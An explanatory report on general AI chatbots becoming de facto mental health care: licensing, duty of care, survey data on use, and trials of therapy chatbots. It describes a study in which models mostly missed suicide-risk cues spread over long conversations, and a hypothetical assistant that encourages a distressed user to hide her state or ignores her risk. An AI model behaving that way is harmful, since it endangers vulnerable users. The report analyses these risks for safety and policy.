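# When AI fills gaps in mental health care, who bears the safety burden

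## What does it mean for a general assistant to become mental health care?

A general assistant is an AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that a company offers for general use. People use these products to draft emails, fix spreadsheets and plan meals, and many also write to them about anxiety, grief, loneliness and sometimes suicide. The companies did not design or test their assistants as mental health care, and the assistants hold no professional licence. Lawmakers and courts have only begun to settle how much responsibility for a user in distress falls to those companies, and how much to the state, clinicians, families and the user.

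Ruth, an invented example, is 41 and runs the payroll at a small firm. She first used a general assistant at work, to check formulas and soften emails, and later opened her own account. In March her doctor referred her for therapy, and the clinic put her on a waiting list. By July she is talking to the assistant most nights about her sleep, her separation and her feeling that she is a burden on her sister. One evening she asks for help with a holiday rota and, partway through, adds that she has put her papers in order and that her sister will have an easier autumn without her to worry about. She does not use the word suicide, and she still wants help with the rota.

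Ruth never went looking for a mental health service. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) point out that users of a general assistant can move from practical questions to emotional ones inside a tool they already know. They surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. Most were already in clinical care, and the respondents' most common reason for using AI was that they did not want to burden other people. The respondents came from Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys, so they cannot be taken to represent all users. Still, their answers give reason to doubt that a waiting list alone explains why Ruth turned to the assistant.

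### Four kinds of tool

General assistants are one of four kinds of AI product used in mental health care. Purpose-built mental health chatbots are designed and offered for mental health support. Woebot, now closed, delivered lessons from cognitive behavioural therapy, and Wysa combines conversation with structured exercises. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, sustain a social or emotional relationship with the user, often through a character with a name and a personality. Software companies also sell AI tools to clinics, including scribes that turn a therapy session into notes.

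Clinic tools differ from the rest because a licensed person is responsible for them. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, a therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but needs the client's written consent before using it on a recorded session, and remains fully responsible for its output. The therapist may not let the AI conduct "therapeutic communication" with the client. The Act defines that phrase to include offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, but only in a clinical or professional setting, so the definition doesn't cover Ruth's assistant, which does much the same thing at her kitchen table.

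The boundaries between the consumer products are less firm. Vaile Wright, a senior director at the American Psychological Association, told advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration that ChatGPT and Character.AI both belong with entertainment and general chatbots, separate from those built for mental health (Wright, 2025, *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*). California law defines companion chatbots by capability, according to *Companion chatbots* (2026), the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a child safety bill. The definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions, and excludes bots that serve only business purposes. An assistant that remembers Ruth's separation from one night to the next arguably fits that definition.

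There are still practical reasons to keep the categories apart. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* found that all ten general assistants it covered had a content policy on self-harm, but only seven of the fifteen companions did. The lack of a policy suggests that nobody at the company has taken on the problem, although having one doesn't prove that a chatbot behaves well.

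Utah's legislators instead looked at what users believe. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) defines a mental health chatbot as a generative AI system that holds conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. In addition, either its supplier must present it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or a reasonable person would have to believe that it can. A product could therefore count as a mental health chatbot even if its maker doesn't want it to. Medical device law more often starts from a product's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker claims for it. Wright urged policymakers to address the gap between what makers say these technologies are for and how people use them.

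### When use turns into care

The phrase "de facto" describes that gap. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* (Refoua, Gigi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to anything the public widely uses for mental health support, whatever its formal status and whether or not it has been clinically validated. In a late-2025 poll for the charity Mental Health UK, 37% of adults reported using AI this way, which supports the claim of wide use. But that claim is about populations, so it doesn't establish when one person's use has become care.

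A general assistant becomes de facto mental health care when people rely on it as mental health care, whatever its maker says it is for. Someone who asks for a breathing exercise before a job interview relies on the assistant about as much as they would on a magazine article. But Ruth goes back every night, tells it things she keeps from her sister, and might well tell the clinic she was coping if it rang. No single message marks the change from casual use to reliance. The company can see how often she writes and what she writes about, but it can't know whom she has stopped calling unless she mentions it.

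"De facto care" describes how people use a general assistant, and people can rely on something that does them no good. Many clinicians would object to the word "care", and the objection is fair as a judgement of quality. In the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, an account of a January 2026 panel discussion, Wright observed that chatbots validate whatever a person is already doing, which "feels very good" but is not therapy. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) identifies an accountability gap when a chatbot stands in for care without the responsibility, or the chance to repair mistakes, that care between people involves.

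For *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (2026), Cooper and colleagues interviewed 24 experts in health technology, ethics, policy and clinical work. They compare some tools to a yoga instructor, who teaches exercises without guaranteeing a health benefit, and others to a primary care provider, who is responsible for delivering treatment effectively. The interviewees thought the second design was more responsible. Ruth relies on her assistant as if it were a primary care provider, but its maker hasn't promised her either kind of service.

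### What a licence does

Professional licensing is the usual way to make someone accountable for care. The rules vary by place and profession, but those for mental health counsellors in the Florida Senate's *Clinical, Counseling, and Psychotherapy Services* (2025), a chapter of the state's statutes, are a good example.

Before practicing independently, an applicant for a license in Florida must pass background screening and complete a master's degree of at least 60 semester hours, with 700 hours of supervised practice, 280 of them in direct work with clients. The applicant must then complete two years of clinical experience under a qualified supervisor and pass an examination in theory and practice. When a trainee sees clients in a private practice, a licensed professional must be on the premises.

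The licence then limits what its holder may do, known as the scope of practice. A Florida counsellor may not prescribe medicines or admit anyone to hospital, and can be disciplined for taking on work that their training has not prepared them for. They can also be disciplined for breaking a client's confidence, subject to exceptions in the statute, and for refusing a client's written request for copies of reports that the client has paid for.

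A nine-member board enforces these rules. Six members are licensed practitioners, and three are members of the public with no tie to the professions. The board can penalise a counsellor whose work falls below the standard of their peers. A counsellor who receives a written inquiry about an investigation has 30 days to reply.

All of this gives the client a practitioner whose competence someone has checked and somewhere to go if the treatment goes wrong, but it doesn't guarantee good therapy.

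A general assistant has been trained on a great deal of text about psychotherapy, but no examiner has watched it with clients and no supervisor reviews its work with Ruth. It has no professional scope of practice, and will help with a rota, a bereavement and a question about medication in the same conversation. What she tells it is covered by a company's privacy policy instead of professional confidentiality, and Refoua and colleagues note that users often cannot tell where their disclosures go or who may read them. If the assistant serves Ruth badly, she can complain to the company, report it to a consumer regulator or sue, but no board can suspend the assistant from practice.

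An assistant's lack of a licence is not decisive, since peer workers, volunteers and coaches can give helpful support without one. Illinois expressly exempts peer support and religious counselling from its Act. Comparing the assistant with a counsellor shows which protections someone else would have to supply or the user would have to do without.

### Not harming and rescuing

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a person or, in some relationships, to protect that person from harm. Reasonable care is roughly the care that a careful person in the same position would take, given how likely and serious the harm is and the burden of preventing it.

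The definition joins a duty not to cause harm with a duty to help, and the law treats the two very differently. Every driver has a duty not to run over a pedestrian. But under English and American law, a stranger who walks past a drowning man generally has no duty to pull him out, even if the rescue would be easy. A lifeguard does, having taken on the job. Courts have also found a duty to act where someone created the danger, or began a rescue and left the victim worse off. Some other countries, including France and Germany, make it a crime to withhold help that one could safely give.

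Suppose Ruth's assistant had encouraged her to hide her state of mind from her sister. Her family would allege that it harmed her, and the dispute would be about whether the company had been careless and whether its carelessness contributed to what followed. If the assistant had instead ignored her remark about the autumn and finished the rota, the complaint would be about a failure to rescue, and the company could reply that it was a bystander. That reply is weaker after four months of nightly conversation than on the first evening, because a product that invites confidences and remembers them begins to look less like a bystander. Whether the company would have a duty to rescue her is unsettled. As of 2025, US courts had still largely not resolved whether developers are liable for what their assistants say, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*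 (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026).

### Six tasks

The safety burden, of which liability is one part, is all the work and cost of preventing harm and dealing with it when it occurs. It consists of six tasks: designing and testing the product, spotting danger, responding to it, handing off to a human, keeping and reporting records, and paying for harm.

Before Ruth types a word, developers decide how readily the assistant agrees with her, what it remembers, and whether pre-release tests include long conversations as well as single alarming messages. Refoua and colleagues want developers to treat excessive agreement as a safety metric in its own right, and to check whether crisis detection stays reliable as a conversation gets longer.

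Spotting danger is hard because people in trouble often mention it in passing. Peart and colleagues asked three experienced mental health support workers to set the response they would expect in nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. They then tested six models on the same everyday conversation, with five worrying cues added for each scenario. When the user gave all five cues in one message, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standard in 26–59% of conversations. When the same cues were scattered over 21 turns, the figure fell to 3–6%. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were 68–97% and 59–87%. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the user was scripted and only three people set the standard. The fall is more informative, since only the placing of the cues changed.

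Trained people also miss danger. The same paper cites figures on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact.

Responding means choosing the next message. The support workers' standards ranged from finishing the chore while gently suggesting help to stopping the chore altogether, and a reply that suits one user may seem intrusive to another. A handoff goes further and moves the person from the chatbot to a human, by showing a crisis line's number, transferring the conversation live, or alerting someone the user chose beforehand. Laura Erickson-Schroth, chief medical officer of the Jed Foundation, a youth mental health charity, told the National Academy of Medicine panel that connecting a distressed person with another human being must be the chatbot's job. But in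 the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the preference for crisis escalation declined as the severity of people's conditions rose, so people in the greatest danger may be the least likely to want a handoff.

Records let other people find out what happened and whether safeguards work, but they also create a file on someone's most distressing moments. From July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report their crisis referrals each year. Paying for harm covers compensation, legal costs and further treatment. California law also lets an injured person claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Where no law or insurance policy assigns these costs, the injured person and their family bear them.

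### Who could carry them

Seven parties could take on some part of this work, and each sees a different part of Ruth's situation. The AI company trained the model and can examine the whole conversation, at least by automated means. A business that deploys the model, such as an app maker or an employer that gives its staff an assistant, chooses settings and may keep its own logs. Ruth's firm would be in this position if she had stayed on her work account. Governments and insurers influence how long she waits for therapy and who pays for it, and governments also set rules for the other parties.

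If a handoff to crisis services succeeded, the staff there would probably know nothing about Ruth's previous four months. Her doctor and the clinic know that she is unwell, but they won't know that she talks to an assistant unless they ask. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist on the National Academy of Medicine panel, tells colleagues to assume that any patient talks to one, especially a young patient. Ruth's sister might notice a change, though Ruth is trying to hide it from her.

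Only Ruth knows what she meant by the remark about the autumn, and she can close the chat window whenever she likes. But a safety plan that depends on her recognising the danger and asking for help assumes she can still do both in a crisis, and that evening she may not have been able to.

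## How large is the gap in care, and who turns to AI because of it?

Ruth at least has a place on a waiting list, but many people with a mental health condition get no treatment at all. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) cites a US government survey for 2023 in which 18% of adolescents aged 12 to 17 had had a major depressive episode in the past year, and 40% of those had received no mental health care. *Examining the role of AI technology in online mental healthcare*, a 2024 review, reports that around a fifth of adults in the US and Canada experience mental illness, and that fewer than half of them have access to treatment or are receiving it.

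A shortage of staff explains part of the gap in care. In August 2024, about 122 million people in the United States, over a third of the population, lived in areas that the Health Resources and Services Administration classed as short of mental health professionals. England's National Health Service aims to give 75% of people referred for talking therapy a first session within six weeks, and 95% within 18 weeks. These targets cover only the first session, so a patient can be seen on time and then wait again for the second. In the poorest countries, care is often unavailable. The World Health Organization's *Mental Health Atlas 2024*, published in September 2025, reported that fewer than 10% of affected people in low-income countries receive care, compared with more than half in richer ones.

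The treatment figures don't separate people who looked for care and couldn't find it from people who never looked. Some of the untreated adolescents will have been too ashamed to ask, and others will have expected the feeling to pass. The 2024 review lists negative attitudes towards seeking help as a barrier, alongside waits, cost and distance. *AI Use for Mental Health Information and Professional Psychological Help-Seeking Intentions*, a survey of Saudi women, found that self-reliance and the belief that a problem was not serious enough were among the most common barriers to professional help. Hiring more therapists would do little for people who don't seek help for these reasons. A chatbot may still reach them, because they can open one without first deciding that they need help.

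### How many people use AI this way

The clearest data on how young Americans use chatbots for mental health come from two surveys led by researchers at RAND, a US research institute. The later survey, reported in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), covered 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. The researchers asked those who had used a chatbot whether they had ever sought mental health advice from one, which they described as advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of the whole sample, 19.2% had done so, which corresponds to about 8 million people nationwide.

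In the team's earlier survey of 1,058 people, conducted in February and March 2025, the figure was 13.1%. It then rose by almost half in about nine months, but the later questionnaire also added "stressed" to the list of feelings and named more products as examples, and either change may account for some of the increase.

Regular use didn't rise. The share of users who sought advice at least monthly fell from 65.5% in the first survey to 42.8% in the second, which works out to 8.6% of all young people in early 2025 and 8.2% in November. The growth came from people who sought advice less than once a month. An assistant becomes de facto care only when people rely on it, so the steady 8% matters more here than the 19% who used one at all.

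In the November survey, 63.3% of the young people who used AI this way had told no one about it, 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. Any safety plan that relies on parents or doctors to step in has to account for most of them not knowing.

KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults online and by telephone between 24 February and 2 March. Sixteen per cent had used an AI tool or chatbot in the past year for information or advice about their mental health, including 28% of those aged 18 to 29 and 8% of those aged 50 and over. The question covers much that would not usually be called care, such as looking up symptoms or general information about a condition, which 11% of adults had done. Nine per cent had talked through personal concerns as they might with a companion, which is closer to what Ruth does at night.

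*General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure from a larger study in England. It analysed answers that 24,132 pupils, mostly aged 11 to 18, gave at school between February and May 2025. Only 662 of them, or 2.7%, had used a general assistant for mental health support in the past year.

NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a Jed Foundation survey of 5,500 American pupils aged 9 to 17. Nearly two-thirds used AI for schoolwork and also used it as a companion or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,805 US adults under 50 for *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* and found that 35% used AI for their mental health in a typical week.

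| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues, February–March 2025 | 1,058 Americans aged 12–21 | Ever sought advice or help from AI when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21 | Ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice, when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | 1,343 US adults | Sought mental health information or advice from AI in the past year | 16% |
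| Ueda and colleagues, October 2025 | 1,805 US adults aged 18–49 | Discussed or dealt with mental health concerns through AI at least one day in a typical week | 35% |
| Okechukwu and colleagues, February–May 2025 | 24,132 pupils in England | Named AI as a source of mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |
| Jed Foundation, reported by NPR in October 2026 | 5,500 US pupils aged 9–17 | Used AI for schoolwork and also for companionship or when distressed | Nearly two-thirds |

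### Why the estimates differ so much

Much of the spread comes from how the questions were worded. Okechukwu and colleagues asked pupils where they had found mental health support and gave them a list that included websites, specialist services and AI. A pupil who had asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam might not think of that as mental health support, but would probably say yes to the RAND question about feeling nervous. The 15-year-old who told NPR that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK after a frightening chemistry test would probably say yes to the Jed Foundation's question.

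Age may also explain part of the difference, since the English pupils had a mean age of 14 and older teenagers use AI more. It can't explain all of it, because 23 of the 229 Americans aged 12 to 14 in the November survey (10%) had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Timing may explain some of it too, since the English survey finished six months earlier.

Ueda and colleagues' weekly figure of 35% is higher than KFF's figures for a whole year, which were 28% for adults under 30 and 18% for those aged 30 to 49. Weekly users are also past-year users, so the two results cannot both be true of the same population and the same behaviour. Ueda and colleagues recruited from a commercial online panel, whose members probably spend more time with digital tools than most people do. They also told respondents that "mental health concerns" could include personal difficulties, and they warn against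 treating their sample as nationally representative.

Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found estimates from 3% to 70% of AI users. The lowest is actually a share of conversations. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, classed 2.9% of 4.5 million conversations as emotional. Someone who writes to an assistant thirty times a month about work and once about a divorce barely affects that percentage, but a survey could count them as a person who uses AI for support. Among the higher estimates, a US poll of 507 adults in December 2025 asked about managing "stress, anxiety, or other" needs and found 54%, more than three times KFF's result a few weeks later.

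Bodner and colleagues estimate that 27% of AI users use it for mental health support. Their average combines surveys of AI users with surveys that also include non-users, such as KFF's, so it is hard to say whom it describes. The five surveys that checked respondents' identities averaged 19%, while the fourteen that did not, or did not report doing so, averaged 36%. They also cite research suggesting that bots may produce 30–50% of the responses to some online surveys. The two sets of surveys differ in other ways too, so fake respondents may not explain the whole difference.

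KFF and the RAND team recruited largely through random sampling, and their results are close to the lower average. The best available estimate is that about one in six American adults and one in five young people have used AI for mental health help, and that a smaller group does so regularly.

### Is it because of the gap?

People in distress use AI more. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress. According to *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (Times Higher Education, 2026), a University of Bath study found that one in four students did so, and that those with the lowest well-being were more likely to. In Ueda and colleagues' survey, people who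 had had suicidal thoughts in the past year were no more likely than others to use AI for their mental health, but their odds of being heavy users were 2.4 times as high. Only 99 respondents were heavy users, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

Distress is not the same as lack of care, though, and many distressed people have a therapist. The best evidence that lack of care itself leads people to use AI is KFF's finding that 30% of uninsured adults had used it for mental health in the past year, compared with 14% of insured adults. Age alone probably doesn't explain this difference. Uninsured people tend to be younger, and younger adults use AI more for both mental and physical health. If age were the only cause, uninsured adults should also use AI more for physical health, but KFF found no difference by insurance there.

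Some people also say they turn to AI partly because care is expensive or hard to get. Among adults who had used AI for any kind of health question, 19% told KFF that the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18% gave having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment as a major reason. Both figures were higher among users under 30, at 29% and 38% respectively. Cost was a major reason for 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000.

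West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026), which reports a Gallup survey of 5,660 adults, shows an even larger difference by income. Of recent users earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Both sets of reasons cover health in general, and only 24% of Gallup's recent users had asked about mental health, so the percentages for mental health alone could be quite different.

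Several findings suggest that cost is not the main reason people turn to AI. In KFF's poll, the most common reason was speed, which 65% of users called a major reason. Ueda and colleagues found no consistent link between income and using AI for mental health, and people outside the labour force used it less than people in it. If cost were the main reason, we would expect people with lower incomes and people outside the labour force to use it more.

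The RAND survey found no significant difference in AI use between metropolitan and other areas, but with only 133 respondents from outside metropolitan areas, it could have missed one. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.57 to 2.08, which is compatible with a large difference in either direction. Hao Yu, a co-author of the survey, argued in Harvard Gazette's *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (2026) that a patient, always available chatbot offers advantages to young people in places with severe shortages of clinicians. That is plausible, but the survey result neither confirms it nor rules it out.

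In the same survey, young people who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months were more likely to have asked a chatbot for advice (27.7%, against about 17% of the rest). After adjustment for age, sex, race and ethnicity, region and type of area, their odds were 1.89 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). Critics of the gap explanation find this result the most useful, because if young people were using AI only as a substitute for absent doctors, those with a doctor to talk to should have needed it less.

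The result is weaker evidence than it looks. People mostly talk to a physician about their mental health when something is wrong, and the survey did not measure how unwell its respondents were. Greater need could have led some of them both to see a physician and to use a chatbot. One conversation with a physician also isn't treatment. Ruth had one in March and was put on a waiting list. Of the 184 young people in the sample who had asked a chatbot for advice, 130 had not spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months.

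Wanting a quick answer is also ambiguous evidence of a gap in care, because the person may have a good therapist who is unavailable at night or may face a long wait for an appointment. In the Gallup survey, 42% of recent users wanted help outside normal business hours, which few outpatient clinics would offer even with no waiting list. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which followed 18 Americans using general assistants for emotional support, counts isolation and stigma as gaps in care, along with missing clinicians and poor insurance. Under that wider definition, AI fills a gap for nearly everyone who confides in it, so the claim that it fills gaps in care becomes hard to test.

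On the narrower definition, cost and access are each a major reason for about one in five people who use AI for health, and the shares are higher among users who are young or poor. Governments and insurers therefore share some responsibility for who ends up relying on an assistant. But these figures don't support treating the products mainly as a stopgap for people who can't get care, and much of the use would probably continue if waits were shorter.

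### Substitute, supplement, bridge and first step

The phrase "AI fills a gap" can refer to four different uses. AI can be a substitute for human care that someone would otherwise have sought, a supplement to care they already receive, a bridge while they are on a waiting list, or a first step towards seeking help. These differences matter for safety because they determine who else could notice trouble.

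Using AI alongside other sources of support seems to be common. Of the 662 English pupils who had used AI for support, 92.1% had also used some other source in the past year, though even a friend or another website counted, and 46.1% had used formal services such as health or social care. About one in six had relied on online sources alone, and 52 pupils had used AI and nothing else. Most had some human help, but more than six in ten wanted further support.

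In the Gallup survey of US adults, more than half of recent users had used AI for their own research before or after seeing a doctor, and 84% still saw a provider. Like the stated reasons, these figures are about health in general. Someone who checks the side effects of a blood pressure tablet after an appointment is supplementing care, but that has little to do with talking to an AI every night about a separation.

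In the same survey, 14% of recent users did not see a provider they would otherwise have seen, because of what the AI told them. This is the clearest sign of substitution. KFF found that 42% of people who asked AI about mental health later followed up with a mental health professional, while 58% of those who asked about physical health later saw a doctor. The remaining mental health users were not all substituting AI for care, since some had a passing worry and others would never have gone to a professional anyway. Neither survey distinguishes people who skipped an unnecessary appointment, which does no harm, from those who needed to be seen.

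The use of AI as a bridge while waiting for care is harder to find in the data, though people who defend AI as a response to shortages often have it in mind. KFF's closest answer option combines having no regular provider with being unable to get an appointment, and only people in the second situation might be waiting for care. In the Gallup survey, 16% of recent users could not get access to a doctor or provider, but this figure doesn't distinguish people on a waiting list from those who had given up or had never had a doctor. To find out how many people use a chatbot while they wait, a health service would have to ask them directly.

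There is more evidence that people use AI as a first step toward care. In KFF's poll, 7% of all adults had used AI to help them decide whether to seek professional mental health care, which is over two-fifths of those who had used it for mental health. Among people who had used AI for health, 41% said a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. In the Gallup survey, 46% of people who had used AI for health information said it made them more confident about talking to a provider or asking questions.

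A person can move between these patterns without noticing. Ruth's assistant has been a bridge since her doctor referred her in March. If the clinic calls in September and she turns down the appointment because she already has the assistant to talk to, it will have become a substitute, even though her evening conversations with it will be the same. If she accepts the appointment and keeps talking to the assistant, it will be a supplement.

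### Does AI draw people away from human care?

Ueda and colleagues asked 511 AI users who had at some time seen a mental health professional whether they went more or less often since starting to use AI for their mental health. Of these, 57.3% reported no change, 28.4% said they went less often, and 14.3% said they went more often. Among heavy users, 51% said they went less often.

That is weak evidence of displacement, because the pattern reverses among people who were still in treatment. Of the 172 who were currently seeing a professional, 15.7% went less often and 25.6% went more often. Of the 339 who had seen one only in the past, 34.8% went less often and 8.6% went more often. People whose therapy had ended would naturally report fewer visits, whether they got better, lost their insurance or preferred the chatbot. The figures for current clients can understate displacement, because they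 exclude anyone whom AI had persuaded to quit therapy. Neither set of figures isolates the effect of AI, and both depend on people's memory of how often they used to go.

The Saudi survey has a similar problem. The more the women used AI for mental health information, the less they intended to seek professional help. AI may have put them off, or women who already disliked the idea of therapy may have gone looking for an alternative.

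A cross-sectional survey questions people once, so it can show that two things are associated but not which came first. It also can't show what people would have done without a chatbot, which any claim of displacement depends on. Following the same people over time helps establish the order of events. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Loneliness appeared to lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, which appeared to make them lonelier over time. The study concerned loneliness, not visits to therapists, but it suggests that causation can run in both directions. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that early data on young people's mental health suggest the same.

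Clinic totals would be a poor guide to displacement, even over several years. Where there is a waiting list, someone else replaces each person who drops out, so the number in treatment can stay the same while AI changes who is in it. A better study would start with people on the day of their referral, ask about their AI use at regular intervals, and check clinic records for who accepted an appointment and who stayed in treatment. It would also need to measure how unwell people were at the start, since the most distressed may be both the heaviest AI users and the most likely to drop out.

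## Do general assistants help or harm the people who use them this way?

If assistants draw some people away from human care, how much that matters depends on how well the assistants help them. Randomised trials give the best evidence of benefit because people are assigned to the chatbot by chance, so the groups should otherwise be alike. But most of the encouraging trials tested purpose-built chatbots with staff on hand, while Ruth uses a general assistant with nobody monitoring.

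### Trials of purpose-built chatbots

Researchers at Dartmouth College developed a chatbot called Therabot using dialogues between therapists and patients. They tested it on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. About half used Therabot for four weeks with daily prompts and could continue for another four, while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% for users with depression and 31% for those with anxiety. These figures cover only the Therabot group, which improved significantly more than the control group. But people on waiting lists often improve a little too, so the chatbot's own effect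 was probably smaller than these figures.

Almost three-quarters of the Therabot group had no other treatment, so a waiting list reasonably represented what they would have had without it. The trial's safety arrangements were less typical of ordinary life. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, concluded that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

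Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, compared Kai, another purpose-built chatbot, with both face-to-face group therapy and a waiting list in a 12-week randomized trial of 995 distressed Israeli university students. On an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, the Kai group finished 2.17 points better than the therapy group and 2.15 points better than the waiting list. Three months later the differences were still 1.65 and 2.08 points, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026).

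If Kai's lead over group therapy was the same as its lead over waiting, then group therapy did no better for anxiety than waiting did. That makes it a poor stand-in for good human care, so the result is weak evidence that a chatbot can beat therapists. Kai also had human support. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* describes a round-the-clock team that the system alerts when it detects acute distress. The investigators thought that conversational AI was probably best used as "an adjunct or early intervention tool", according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults*.

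A smaller Chinese trial of 90 young adults over four weeks in 2024 found less benefit (*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, 2026).

In one trial, some participants used a GPT-3.5 chatbot set up to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, some wrote to trained student counsellors, and some got no treatment. Neither treatment was clearly better than none, although with 30 people in each group the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers told both treatment groups that their therapist was an AI. Participants who actually had the AI still rated their treatment as less helpful than those who had a counsellor, so prejudice against machines can't explain the difference.

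Researchers often express results like these as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies and found an effect on depression of 0.40 in the chatbots' favour. The effect on anxiety was 0.03 across eight studies, which is negligible.

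Studies without a comparison group show larger improvements. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 US adults who used a model trained for mental health. Depression scores improved by 0.93 within ten weeks, though 57.2% of participants were classed as non-responders. People often look for help when they feel worst and then improve anyway, so the study can't show how much of the improvement the chatbot caused.

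### Trials of general assistants

The trial closest to Ruth's situation used ordinary ChatGPT, running mostly on GPT-4o. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, asked 60 adults to talk to it about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for three weeks. Another 44 used a therapy app called ChatMind, and 43 used neither. On a standard depression questionnaire, the ChatGPT group improved more than the group that used neither (d = 0.44), and the ChatMind group improved about as much (d = 0.47). Neither chatbot produced a significant benefit on a second depression scale, or on measures of anxiety and well-being.

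The one positive result for ChatGPT is tentative. The researchers treated that comparison as exploratory and did not correct for testing several outcomes. Participants knew which group they were in, and nobody in psychiatric treatment could join. ChatGPT and ChatMind had similar results, but the groups were too small to show that a general assistant is as good as a therapy app, and they could hide a real difference in either direction.

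An assistant's instructions may matter a good deal. In *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025), a pilot trial with 60 Afghan women, anxiety and depression fell significantly among women who used GPT-4 with instructions to listen with empathy and without judgement. Women who used GPT-4 without those instructions and women on the waiting list did less well. Ruth is unlikely to think of writing such instructions herself, but a company could add them for every user.

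*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a tougher comparison, in which 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most about a problem with their health, career or relationships and the rest about their hobbies. About 75% of those who discussed a problem later said they had followed the advice. Straight after the conversation, the problem group's well-being was slightly lower than the hobby group's, and two to three weeks later there was no difference. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether talking to one is better than not talking to one. It suggests that getting advice about a problem has little lasting benefit for well-being beyond that of a chat about hobbies.

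People may still feel better in the moment. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that people had higher momentary well-being after talking with a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially when the topic was negative, but leaves open whether the improvement lasts.

| Trial | People and length | Compared with | Safety cover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
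| Therabot, Dartmouth | 210 adults, 4 weeks plus 4 of optional use | Waiting list | Staff reviewed conversations and intervened | Better than waiting on all three conditions |
| Kai, Shoshani and colleagues | 995 students, 12 weeks | Group therapy and waiting list | Human team on call day and night | Better than both on anxiety, better than waiting on depression |
| GPT-3.5 therapy bot, *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* | 90 young adults, 4 weeks | Student counsellors and no help | Researchers monitored every conversation | No clear advantage over no help |
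| ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Kuta and colleagues | 147 adults, 3 weeks | Therapy app and no help | ChatGPT's own safeguards | Better than no help on one of two depression scales |
| GPT-4o, Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 adults, one conversation | Chatbot conversation about hobbies | Automatic filter for harmful replies | No lasting difference |

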